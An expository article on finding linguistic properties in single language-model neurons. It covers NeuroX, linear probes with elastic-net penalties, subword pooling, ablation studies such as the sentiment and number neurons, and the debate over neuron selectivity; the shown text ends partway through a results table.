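# Finding linguistic properties in individual neurons of language models: NeuroX, probing and concept erasure

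## What a neuron is, and how activations are sorted by labelled concept

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers in a series of steps, and produces a score for each possible next or missing word. In neuron-level interpretation, researchers study single numbers inside that process and look for ones that track a property people can name, such as whether a word is a noun, a verb is in the past tense, or a news article is about sport.

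The earliest studies of this kind on language, in the mid-2010s, were manual. A researcher watched one neuron while a network processed text and noticed that it followed, say, quotation marks or brackets. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced an automatic search. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2019, and the team released its code as part of NeuroX, an open-source library that has since grown to cover several competing methods. Most of these methods start by labelling a text, running the model on it, recording the neurons' activations and sorting them by label. The details of the sorting affect all later results.

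### Layers, activations and two kinds of neuron

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can change with the words around it. The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write a layer as:

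h′ = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector h_out is the token's hidden state after that layer. It is called "hidden" because it lies between the model's input and output. In the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and many of these studies use, the hidden state has 768 numbers at every layer.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a 2022 survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any network component. In the research around NeuroX, the word usually refers to a hidden-state neuron, which is one of those 768 positions in a layer's output. Its activation is the value at that position for a given input. Position 301 in layer 7, for example, is always the same neuron, but its activation changes from token to token. Dalvi and colleagues used the word this way too, although they studied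 recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and carries a hidden state along.

Later work often means something else. Inside the feed-forward block the computation is

MLP(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where the matrix W₁ expands the vector to a much greater length, the function σ acts on each number of the expanded vector separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. A feed-forward neuron is one number of the expanded vector, taken after σ. The two meanings refer to different objects, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other without further work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the activations inside the feed-forward block with the block's output when they searched Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, for the units behind subject-verb agreement. The sets they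 found were about a hundred times smaller among the inner activations. Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that σ treats each coordinate on its own and so gives the model a reason to line up its features with single coordinates. The block's output has no such function applied to it.

Hidden-state neurons lack that direct reason too, so they may not mean anything individually. Rotating the axes of a vector space can change every coordinate while preserving all the distances between words. If a model's own axes were arbitrary, searching its neurons would reveal no more than searching random mixtures of them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models from six families. The researchers matched each neuron in one model with its most strongly correlated neuron in another, measured the correlation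 on fresh sentences, and repeated the exercise after a random rotation. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. The match with features of morphology, syntax and word meaning also declined under rotation. However, a rotation chosen to give the best match did better than the models' own axes. It is therefore reasonable to look for concepts in single hidden-state neurons, though any given concept may not lie on one axis.

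### Probes and ablation

This research often uses probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a label, such as a part-of-speech tag, from a model's activations. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each neuron one weight per label. For each label, it multiplies every neuron's activation by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, then it predicts the label with the highest total.

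Ablation means switching neurons off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measuring what gets worse. Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in the input to a trained probe and measured its accuracy. They also zeroed neurons in the running model and measured the quality of its translations or word predictions. Only the second kind of ablation is evidence of how the model itself uses a neuron. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, setting it to zero may make the model behave oddly just because the value is unusual. Arora and colleagues therefore used mean ablation in their main tests, replacing each ablated activation with its average over a dataset.

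### From labelled text to one set of vectors per concept

The preparation starts with a concept, which Sajjad and colleagues loosely define as a group of words that are coherent with respect to a linguistic property. In one of their examples, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the word "Obama" is a proper noun under part-of-speech tagging and a person under semantic tagging. The same word and its recorded vector can thus belong to several concepts, so a single run of the model provides the vectors for all of them.

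Labels can come from annotated texts, automatic taggers or simple rules. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) takes its labels from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection of grammatically annotated texts, and covers 13 attributes, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages. Dalvi and colleagues ran standard automatic taggers over 20,000 sentences to train their probes, and also used official test sets of 4,000. Where no annotation exists, the NeuroX library can produce a crude one. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes three ways to mark words as positive examples: a list of words, a regular expression (a search pattern such as "only digits"), or a short Python function. The sample function accepts every word that ends in "-ing". This is quick, but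 it would also accept "king" and "nothing", so a user who wants only gerunds would have to remove such words.

Next the model processes the text, and the software saves the hidden state of every token at every layer. For BERT base, twelve layers and the initial embeddings come to 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers per word, or about 40 kilobytes at standard precision. NeuroX offers a half-precision mode to save space. The words, labels and vectors must match one to one. The NeuroX loader deletes any sentence with a mismatch and stops with an error if too many sentences fail.

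Labels apply to words, but models compute on tokens, so the two can easily mismatch. BERT's tokenizer splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", while the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits it into "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". The researcher has to merge the vectors for these pieces into one. NeuroX can keep the first piece's vector, keep the last piece's (the default), or average them all. If a neuron takes the values 0, 0 and 6 on the three pieces of a word, its recorded activation is 0 using the first piece, 6 using the last, and 2 using the average.

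How much it matters which subword piece represents a word varies with the language. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) trained probes on the sixth layer of multilingual BERT to choose among 12 cases of Finnish nouns. The probe reached 33.0% accuracy with the first piece and 90.7% with the last. Finnish marks case at the end of the word, and the tokenizer splits 67.3% of Finnish words, against 14.3% of English ones. The gap narrows in higher layers, perhaps because attention has had more chances to pass information between the pieces. For Arabic noun case, the first piece did slightly better, at 76.5% against 73.3% for the last. Averaging can also do better than keeping only the last unit. For a translation model that works on single characters, *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports 94.80% accuracy on part of speech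 with the average over a word's characters and 88.16% with the last character alone. These figures concern whole vectors and not single neurons, but a neuron ranking starts from the same merged vectors, so a neuron that reacts only to the Finnish case ending will look useless if only the first piece is kept.

After merging, each word has one vector per layer, and the vectors are grouped into one set per label. With labels like noun, verb and adjective, each set can be compared with the others. With a single concept, such as "year", the researcher has to decide what counts as a negative example. NeuroX's code puts every non-matching word into the negative set, so a few years may be compared with many thousands of other words. NeuroX can optionally take a random sample of the negatives to match the number of positives.

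The choice of negative examples matters more here than balance. If the positives are past-tense verbs and the negatives are all other words, a neuron that responds to any verb will separate the two sets fairly well, even if its activation doesn't depend on tense. Antverg and Belinkov avoid this by using only words that have the attribute being studied. For grammatical gender, they leave out words such as English "pizza", which has none, and compare masculine words with feminine ones.

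### Three notations for one step

The literature writes this sorting in three ways, which look less alike than they are. Dalvi and colleagues work with pairs {z_i, l_i}, where z_i is the vector of the i-th word and l_i its label. Antverg and Belinkov write q(z) for the mean vector of all words with the label z. (The letter z stands for a vector in one paper and for a label in the other, an easy thing to trip over.) Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, collect all vectors from a layer in a set H, divide it into a subset H_c for each concept c, and credit this preparation to the earlier studies. In a common notation:

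H_c = { z_i : l_i = c }

q(c) = (sum of all vectors in H_c) / (number of vectors in H_c)

H_c is the set of pairs that share the label c, and q(c) is the mean activation over that set. The sets contain the same information as the pairs, but the means leave out how widely the activations vary and how neurons vary together. Methods differ in how much of this information they need. Linguistic Correlation Analysis trains a linear probe on the pairs, Probeless compares the means, and Haider and colleagues compute activation ranges from the mean and spread of each set.

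A made-up model with three neurons shows the step in full. It has processed three nouns and three verbs. The first noun has the vector (5.0, 1.0, 2), the first verb (5.1, −1.0, 1), and so on down the columns of activations:

| | Activations on nouns | Noun mean | Activations on verbs | Verb mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0, −1.2, −0.8 | −1.0 |
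| Neuron 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 1, 0, 2 | 1.0 |

Here H_noun and H_verb hold three vectors each. For neuron 3, the noun mean is (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2 and the verb mean is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1. The columns of means are q(noun) = (5.0, 1.0, 2.0) and q(verb) = (5.0, −1.0, 1.0).

### Assumptions behind the labels

Sorting activations by label assumes that the labels match the categories the model uses. Those categories may differ from a grammar book's, and Barez and colleagues stress that a concept inside a model may have no natural human description at all. If a model treats place names quite differently from other nouns, a single noun set mixes two groups, and its mean may describe neither. Automatic taggers also mislabel some words, which puts their vectors in the wrong sets.

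The corpus must also be representative. Sajjad and colleagues point out that a neuron may represent something that never occurs in the text under study, in which case sorting activations will not reveal it. A neuron may also seem to respond to nouns in general only because of the particular nouns in the corpus. Dalvi and colleagues took the English sentences for training their probes from United Nations documents, where the nouns are very different from those in novels or text messages.

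The most troublesome assumption is that a word's property can't be predicted from its identity alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe can learn to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence. When Dalvi and colleagues gave each English word its most frequent part-of-speech tag, regardless of context, they got 91.6% of tags right. A probe on the activations of their translation model reached 93.5%, and one on their language model reached 92.9%. The neurons may well encode syntax, but an accuracy above 90% is weak evidence of this when a lookup table does nearly as well.

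Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorize. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. Such tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing words. On ELMo, a pretrained recurrent model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, so it memorized a good deal. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

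A partial remedy is to choose data that makes memorization less useful to a probe. Antverg and Belinkov dropped every label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any part of their data. This removed mostly function words such as pronouns and determiners, which belong to small closed classes that a probe can memorize.

### From word tags to document classes

The meaning of "concept" has shifted in recent work. Haider and colleagues still mention nouns and verbs in their definition, but their experiments use labels for whole texts: positive or negative for IMDB film reviews; world, sports, business, or science and technology for AG-News stories; and 14 categories for DBPedia encyclopedia articles. The sorting works as before, with texts in place of words.

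Activations must again be merged, this time into one vector for the entire text. Sajjad and colleagues describe two common solutions, aggregating the activations over all the words or using the special classification token that BERT places at the start of its input. For recurrent networks, NeuroX can use the vector of the final token. The labels are also coarser than word tags. Haider and colleagues reproduce an AG-News item about a single gene that turned laboratory animals into marathon racers. It is a science story with sports vocabulary, but the dataset allows only one label per text. A neuron that separates sports stories from business stories may be responding to the topic, or only to a few words that sports reporters use a lot, much as a neuron that appears to detect verbs may respond only to "walk".

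Researchers still use word tags as well as these document labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) sorts the words of an annotated corpus by part of speech, but it examines the units of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses a model's vectors using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active at once.

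## Single neurons found in recurrent networks, 2015 to 2019

The first studies of single neurons in language models used recurrent networks, mostly of a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one step at a time, where a step is a character, a byte or a word. Each of its neurons has a memory value c, which changes at every step, and an output h:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

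h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The network computes a candidate value g from the current input and its previous state. It also computes three "gates" between 0 and 1. The input gate i controls how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate f controls how much of the old value stays, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. With f = 1 and i = 0, a neuron keeps its old value, so in principle one neuron can store one fact about a text for hundreds of steps. The papers call these neurons "cells" or "units".

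### Reading text coloured by activation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). To inspect a neuron, they printed a passage and coloured each character by the neuron's value of tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1.

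Some neurons had patterns that were easy to interpret. One neuron's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if" in the code, and one grew more active as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation neuron stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such neurons first develop on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

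They also had evidence that the networks used this kind of information. They compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in the novel, and closing braces in the code that were more than 20 characters after the opening brace. But they didn't switch off any neurons, so the comparison doesn't show whether the line-length neuron was responsible for the better line breaks.

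Sajjad and colleagues point out that searching for neurons by colouring text is subjective, requires a person to look at every neuron, and misses properties that several neurons represent together. The early finds also had little to do with language. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for visualising hidden states, notes that recurrent networks could match quotes and count parentheses, but that it was unclear whether they learned phrases, grammar or topics.

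### Sorting contexts and measuring correlations

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, looked for grammar more directly. Their model had two recurrent networks that shared word vectors and trained on the same image captions. One predicted the next word of a caption, and the other predicted a vector describing the image. Both used gated recurrent units, a simpler alternative to the LSTM.

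With their first method, top-K contexts, the researchers picked a neuron and looked for its concept. They ran a set of captions through the model, recorded every neuron's activation at every word, sorted the words by the chosen neuron's activation, and read the highest-ranked ones with the words before them. For one neuron in the image network, the top 20 three-word contexts all concerned home electronics. One in the next-word network responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". This method is quicker than reading coloured text, but a person still has to name the pattern, and the top 20 contexts leave out words that activate the neuron only moderately.

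In their second method, Kádár and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, to predict each word's grammatical role, such as subject or possessive. Its inputs were the network's activations, the word itself and the neighbouring words. Because the probe already had the words, a neuron should get a large weight only if it adds information that the words don't provide. For each role, the researchers took the five neurons with the largest weights and read the contexts that activated each one most. Some neurons still seemed to detect particular words, including one for "his", "her" and "their". A more abstract neuron in the next-word network responded to the object of a preposition, after "at a" or "in a", but not to the preposition itself.

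To compare the two networks as wholes, they calculated the mutual information between each neuron's activation A, sorted into 20 bins, and its context C:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) · log [ p(a, c) / (p(a) · p(c)) ]

The sum runs over all bins a and contexts c. It is zero when the activation doesn't help predict the context. The context was either a sequence of one to three words or the matching sequence of grammatical roles. Relative to the image network, the next-word network scored higher on roles than on words, so its neurons were more closely tied to syntax. This correlation across whole networks doesn't show whether either network relies on any particular neuron.

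Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length*, studied length, a numerical rather than categorical property. They asked how a translation network stops at the right point without receiving an explicit word count. In a tiny LSTM trained to copy strings of letters, one neuron's value moved steadily in one direction as the network read and back again as it wrote. In a full translation model, they used regression to predict length from the neurons' values and found a group of neurons that together tracked it.

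### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron of this period came from a classifier. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors. They then ran labelled reviews through it, kept the neurons' final values, and trained a logistic regression to separate positive reviews from negative ones. The training minimized

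prediction error + λ · Σ |w_j|

where w_j is the weight on neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. When the researchers inspected the remaining weights, one neuron stood out.

On IMDB film reviews, the neuron's final values formed two separate humps, one for each sentiment. A simple threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 while the model generated text, and got mostly positive or mostly negative reviews. The effect was weaker for negative reviews, some of which included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They gave examples of the generated text but did not report how large the effect was.

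Radford and colleagues speculate that the model represents sentiment in one neuron because the LSTM's gates act on each neuron separately, which may cause features to line up with single neurons. Arora and colleagues later gave the same kind of explanation for feed-forward neurons.

Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the sentiment neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. This doesn't follow, because other neurons may hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference by retraining the classifier without the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, accuracy was 92.28% with all neurons, 91.77% without the sentiment neuron, and 91.46% with the sentiment neuron alone. On a set of shorter film reviews, removing the neuron raised accuracy slightly, from 91.76%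 to 91.87%. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets gave higher accuracy than the sentiment neuron on the shorter reviews.

So the neuron is sufficient for good classification but not necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input and left the language model intact. Their result shows that other neurons also carry sentiment information, but the model may still rely heavily on this neuron when generating text. They also trained a new copy of the model and again found a sentiment neuron, with the opposite sign, so the finding was not specific to one training run. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that one direction in activation space, not necessarily a single neuron, mostly captures sentiment in later models.

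### Number neurons found by ablation

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, began by testing how ablating single neurons affects subject-verb agreement. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy" despite the plural "cars" in between. The model passes an item if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers built 600 sentences from templates for each combination of singular and plural, and repeated the tests with each of the 1,300 neurons set to zero in turn.

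Only two neurons, numbers 776 and 988, consistently brought the model to around chance on the hard sentences:

| Test sentences | Intact model | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | drop under 10 points | drop under 10 points |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
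| "the boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.0% |
| "the boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2% | 63.7% | drop under 10 points |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | drop under 10 points |

Neuron 776 matters for plural subjects and neuron 988 for singular ones, and their gates behave accordingly. When the network reads a singular subject, neuron 988's input gate opens and a new value enters its memory. The input gate then closes after a small delay and the forget gate stays near 1, which keeps the second noun from overwriting the value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The neuron's outgoing weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, so the stored value favours one form over the other.

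The network still handles easy sentences when either neuron is removed because other neurons also encode the number of a nearby noun. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more neurons that follow the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten together hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten, an effect that removing one neuron at a time would not have revealed.

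They also used a classifier-like method to find what signals to the gates that the subject's verb is still to come. They trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, using an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and so tends to share weight among related neurons. Neuron 1150 was among those with unusually large weights. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after. Its connections to the forget gates of number neurons 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its connections to their input gates were strongly negative. Neuron 1150 therefore pushes both number neurons to keep what they have stored while it is active.

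Lakretz and colleagues' evidence is the strongest of the period, because the ablation result, the readable mechanism and the connections between neurons are consistent with one another. They also replicated the key findings in models with other random starting points and settings. However, the evidence covers only one grammatical property in English, and it required purpose-built sentences. On the natural corpus, removing neuron 988 had no large effect.

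### Do selective neurons matter?

Meanwhile, research on image classifiers had raised a more general doubt. A neuron that responds to one category is easy to notice and to describe, but it may be no more important to the network than its neighbours. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each neuron's class selectivity:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

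Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all the others. A neuron averaging 0.9 on aeroplanes and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. (This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe, which compares accuracy on real and random labels.)

Morcos and colleagues then ablated neurons one by one in three networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and large photographs (ImageNet). If selective neurons mattered more, selectivity would correlate with the damage from ablation. The rank correlation was only 0.095 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. They concluded that selective neurons might even harm a network, and that methods that focus on studying them might be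 misleading. They had measured selectivity only for classes, and noted that neurons selective for simpler features could be different.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage was real but barely showed in overall accuracy. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

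Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage from ablating it, but found that selectivity predicts the damage to the worst-hit class quite well. The worst of 365 class results will often look bad by chance, so their control is important. They rotated the space of activations at random and ablated the new axes instead, which did less damage to single classes. The original neurons were therefore more specialized than random mixtures of them.

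Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later manipulated class selectivity during training instead of studying it in trained networks. They added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, while increasing it lowered accuracy in every model they tried. A network can evidently do without selective neurons. This is consistent with Zhou's result, because a network that has developed a bed neuron in ordinary training may still depend on it to recognize bedrooms.

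The results for the number neurons are consistent with this. Removing neuron 988 made little difference on the natural corpus but lowered accuracy by 33 points on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. An ablation test on a language model therefore needs examples in which the correct answer depends on the property being tested.

### The missing general search

The studies of recurrent networks produced convincing examples, but each used a different method. Karpathy and colleagues had no labels and inspected neurons by eye. Kádár and colleagues used labels for grammatical roles, then read the contexts of a handful of neurons by hand. Radford and colleagues found one neuron for one label. Lakretz and colleagues tested every neuron, but only for agreement, with sentences they had designed for it. Their approach was also hard to extend to groups of neurons, since 1,300 neurons form 844,350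 pairs and far more sets of three or more.

Classifier weights were the most promising basis for a general method because one training run scores all neurons together, but the scores depend on the penalty used in training. An L1 penalty may keep one of several similar neurons and discard the others, which can make a single neuron seem to hold all of a model's information about sentiment. An L2 penalty spreads weight so widely that specialized neurons are harder to pick out. None of these studies offered a general procedure for ranking every neuron in a model by its relevance to a chosen labelled property. Dalvi and colleagues proposed one at the end of 2018, using a linear probe that combines the two penalties.

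## Ranking neurons with a linear classifier: the 2019 NeuroX studies

Dalvi and colleagues proposed Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which trains one linear probe on all of a network's neurons together and ranks the neurons by the probe's weights. The method works for any property that people or programs can label. The researchers applied it to LSTM translation models (English to French, French to English and German to English) and to LSTM language models that predicted the next word in the same source languages. In the translation models, they studied the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Each of its two layers read the sentence in both directions, which gave 2,000 neurons per word in total.

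The main advantage of ranking neurons by their weights, as Linguistic Correlation Analysis does, is that it requires only one probe per property. A more direct way to find the 50 most informative neurons would be to train a probe on each neuron alone, keep the best neuron, then try each remaining neuron alongside it, and so on. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, estimated that for BERT's 768 neurons this would take about 38,400 probes for a single property.

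### The probe and its two penalties

For a word with activation vector z, the probe gives each label l a probability:

P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · z)

Here θ_l is the list of weights for label l, one per neuron, and θ_l · z is the sum of each activation times its weight. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Training looks for the weights that minimize

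−Σ_i log P(l_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two are the L1 and L2 penalties, which grow with the size of the weights. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths. Statisticians call this combination of penalties an elastic net. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced it for problems such as finding disease-related genes, where many inputs are irrelevant and the relevant ones often come in correlated groups.

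An example with two identical neurons shows why Dalvi and colleagues wanted both the L1 and L2 penalties. Suppose the neurons always have the same activation and their weights in the probe must sum to 2. Weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1, and the same L1 penalty, since |2| + |0| = |1| + |1| = 2. With L1 alone, one neuron could therefore end up at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom by chance. The L2 penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 for the uneven split and 1² + 1² = 2 for the even one, so adding it pushes the two weights to be equal. The L1 penalty is still useful because it shrinks the weights of irrelevant neurons towards zero.

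Zou and Hastie proved that identical inputs get identical weights whenever λ₂ is above zero. For similar inputs, they proved that in linear regression the difference between two weights of the same sign is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This limit is small when ρ is close to 1, but it grows as λ₂ shrinks.

Dalvi and colleagues chose a very small λ₂ after trying a grid of penalties on English part-of-speech tagging, where the probe without penalties scored 94.01%. An L1 penalty of 0.001 alone cut this to 82.80%, while the same amount of L2 left it at 93.71%. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which scored 93.40%, and kept these values in all their experiments. With L1 at that level, adding the L2 penalty changed accuracy by only 0.01 points, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the L2 term was strong enough to spread weight across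 correlated neurons. NeuroX's current code sets both penalties to zero by default, so users who want an elastic net have to set them.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single label, the researcher ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their weights, from largest to smallest. A strongly negative weight counts as much as a strongly positive one, because a neuron whose activation reliably falls on verbs is as useful for detecting them as one whose activation rises.

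A property such as part of speech has many labels, each with its own ranking of neurons. Dalvi and colleagues merge these rankings using each label's "weight mass", the sum of its absolute weights. For each label, the algorithm finds the fewest top neurons that cover a small share of this mass, say 1%, and puts them at the front of the overall ranking. It then raises the share step by step to 100%, each time adding the neurons that newly qualify for at least one label.

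Here is a made-up example with two labels and four neurons, with the signs already removed:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Each label has a weight mass of 10. At 1%, neuron A is enough for nouns and neuron C for verbs, so these two come first. Nothing changes until 51%, when C is no longer enough for verbs and D joins the ranking. At 61%, A is no longer enough for nouns, so B joins last. The overall order is A and C, then D, then B.

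Neurons that enter the ranking at the same step, such as A and C, are in arbitrary order, according to NeuroX's documentation. The first step adds the top neuron for every label, so with 40 labels the order of the first 40 neurons may be arbitrary. Smaller steps reduce this problem later in the ranking but not at the first step.

Antverg and Belinkov criticized the algorithm for a different reason, that it takes equally many neurons from each label. If ten neurons matter for one label and two for another, the first ten places would hold five from each, and three unimportant neurons would rank above five important ones. This objection holds if the weights of both labels are about equally spread out. But if two neurons hold nearly all of a label's weight mass, those two make up the required share for most of the procedure, and the algorithm adds few others for that label. Antverg and Belinkov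 instead ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight over all labels, a simpler rule that worked better in their early experiments.

### Weights and the scale of activations

A neuron's weight also depends on the size of its activations. Suppose neuron A is 0.1 on nouns and −0.1 on verbs, while neuron B is 1 on nouns and −1 on verbs. They separate the two classes equally well, but adding 1 to the score for "noun" takes a weight of 10 on A and only 1 on B. If both contribute equally to the probe's prediction, A will rank far above B.

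Penalizing the weights can reverse the order, because the same contribution adds ten times as much to an L1 penalty through A as through B, and a hundred times as much to an L2 penalty. A penalized probe will therefore tend to rely on B. With or without a penalty, the ranking would rate one neuron as more important than the other, though both are equally informative.

The usual remedy is to standardize the activations first, so that every neuron has the same mean and spread. Zou and Hastie assume standardized inputs throughout their analysis. NeuroX's probe-training function doesn't rescale activations, which leaves this step to the user. The problem is probably milder in LSTMs than in transformers, because an LSTM neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues list variance, correlated neurons and the choice of penalty among the things that can distort a weight-based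 ranking.

### Accuracy against a lookup table

A probe's weights are only worth ranking if the probe has learned the property. Dalvi and colleagues therefore compared the probes with the lookup table mentioned earlier, which gives each word its most frequent tag. Besides part of speech, they tested morphological tags, which add details such as person and number, and semantic tags, with categories such as location or month of the year. The results, in percent, were:

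| | Lookup table | Probe on translation model | Probe on language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

Dalvi and colleagues write that the probes beat the lookup table in every case except French part of speech in the language model. Their results table has a second exception, French morphology in the translation model, where the probe scored 88.0% and the lookup table 89.5%.

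Most of the other margins are small, so for most of these scores, as for English part of speech, the probe may mainly be recognizing words. The neurons with the largest weights would then be those that best identify words, and calling them "verb neurons" or "noun neurons" would be misleading. The evidence that the probe does more than recognize words is strongest for English semantic tags and German part of speech in the translation model, with margins of 5.9 and 4.3 points.

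However, the comparison slightly favors the lookup table, which receives the word itself, while the probe has to infer it from the activations. A probe that only matches the table's accuracy may be worse at identifying words but compensate by using context. Testing the probe on words that take different tags in different sentences, such as "walk", would help to separate the effects of word identity and context.

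### Keeping only the top or bottom neurons

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings by keeping a small share of the neurons and discarding the rest. In the first version, they left the trained probe as it was and set all other activations to zero. In the second, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies with 10% of the neurons:

| | All neurons | Top 10%, same probe | Bottom 10%, same probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
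|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation models** | | | | | |
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
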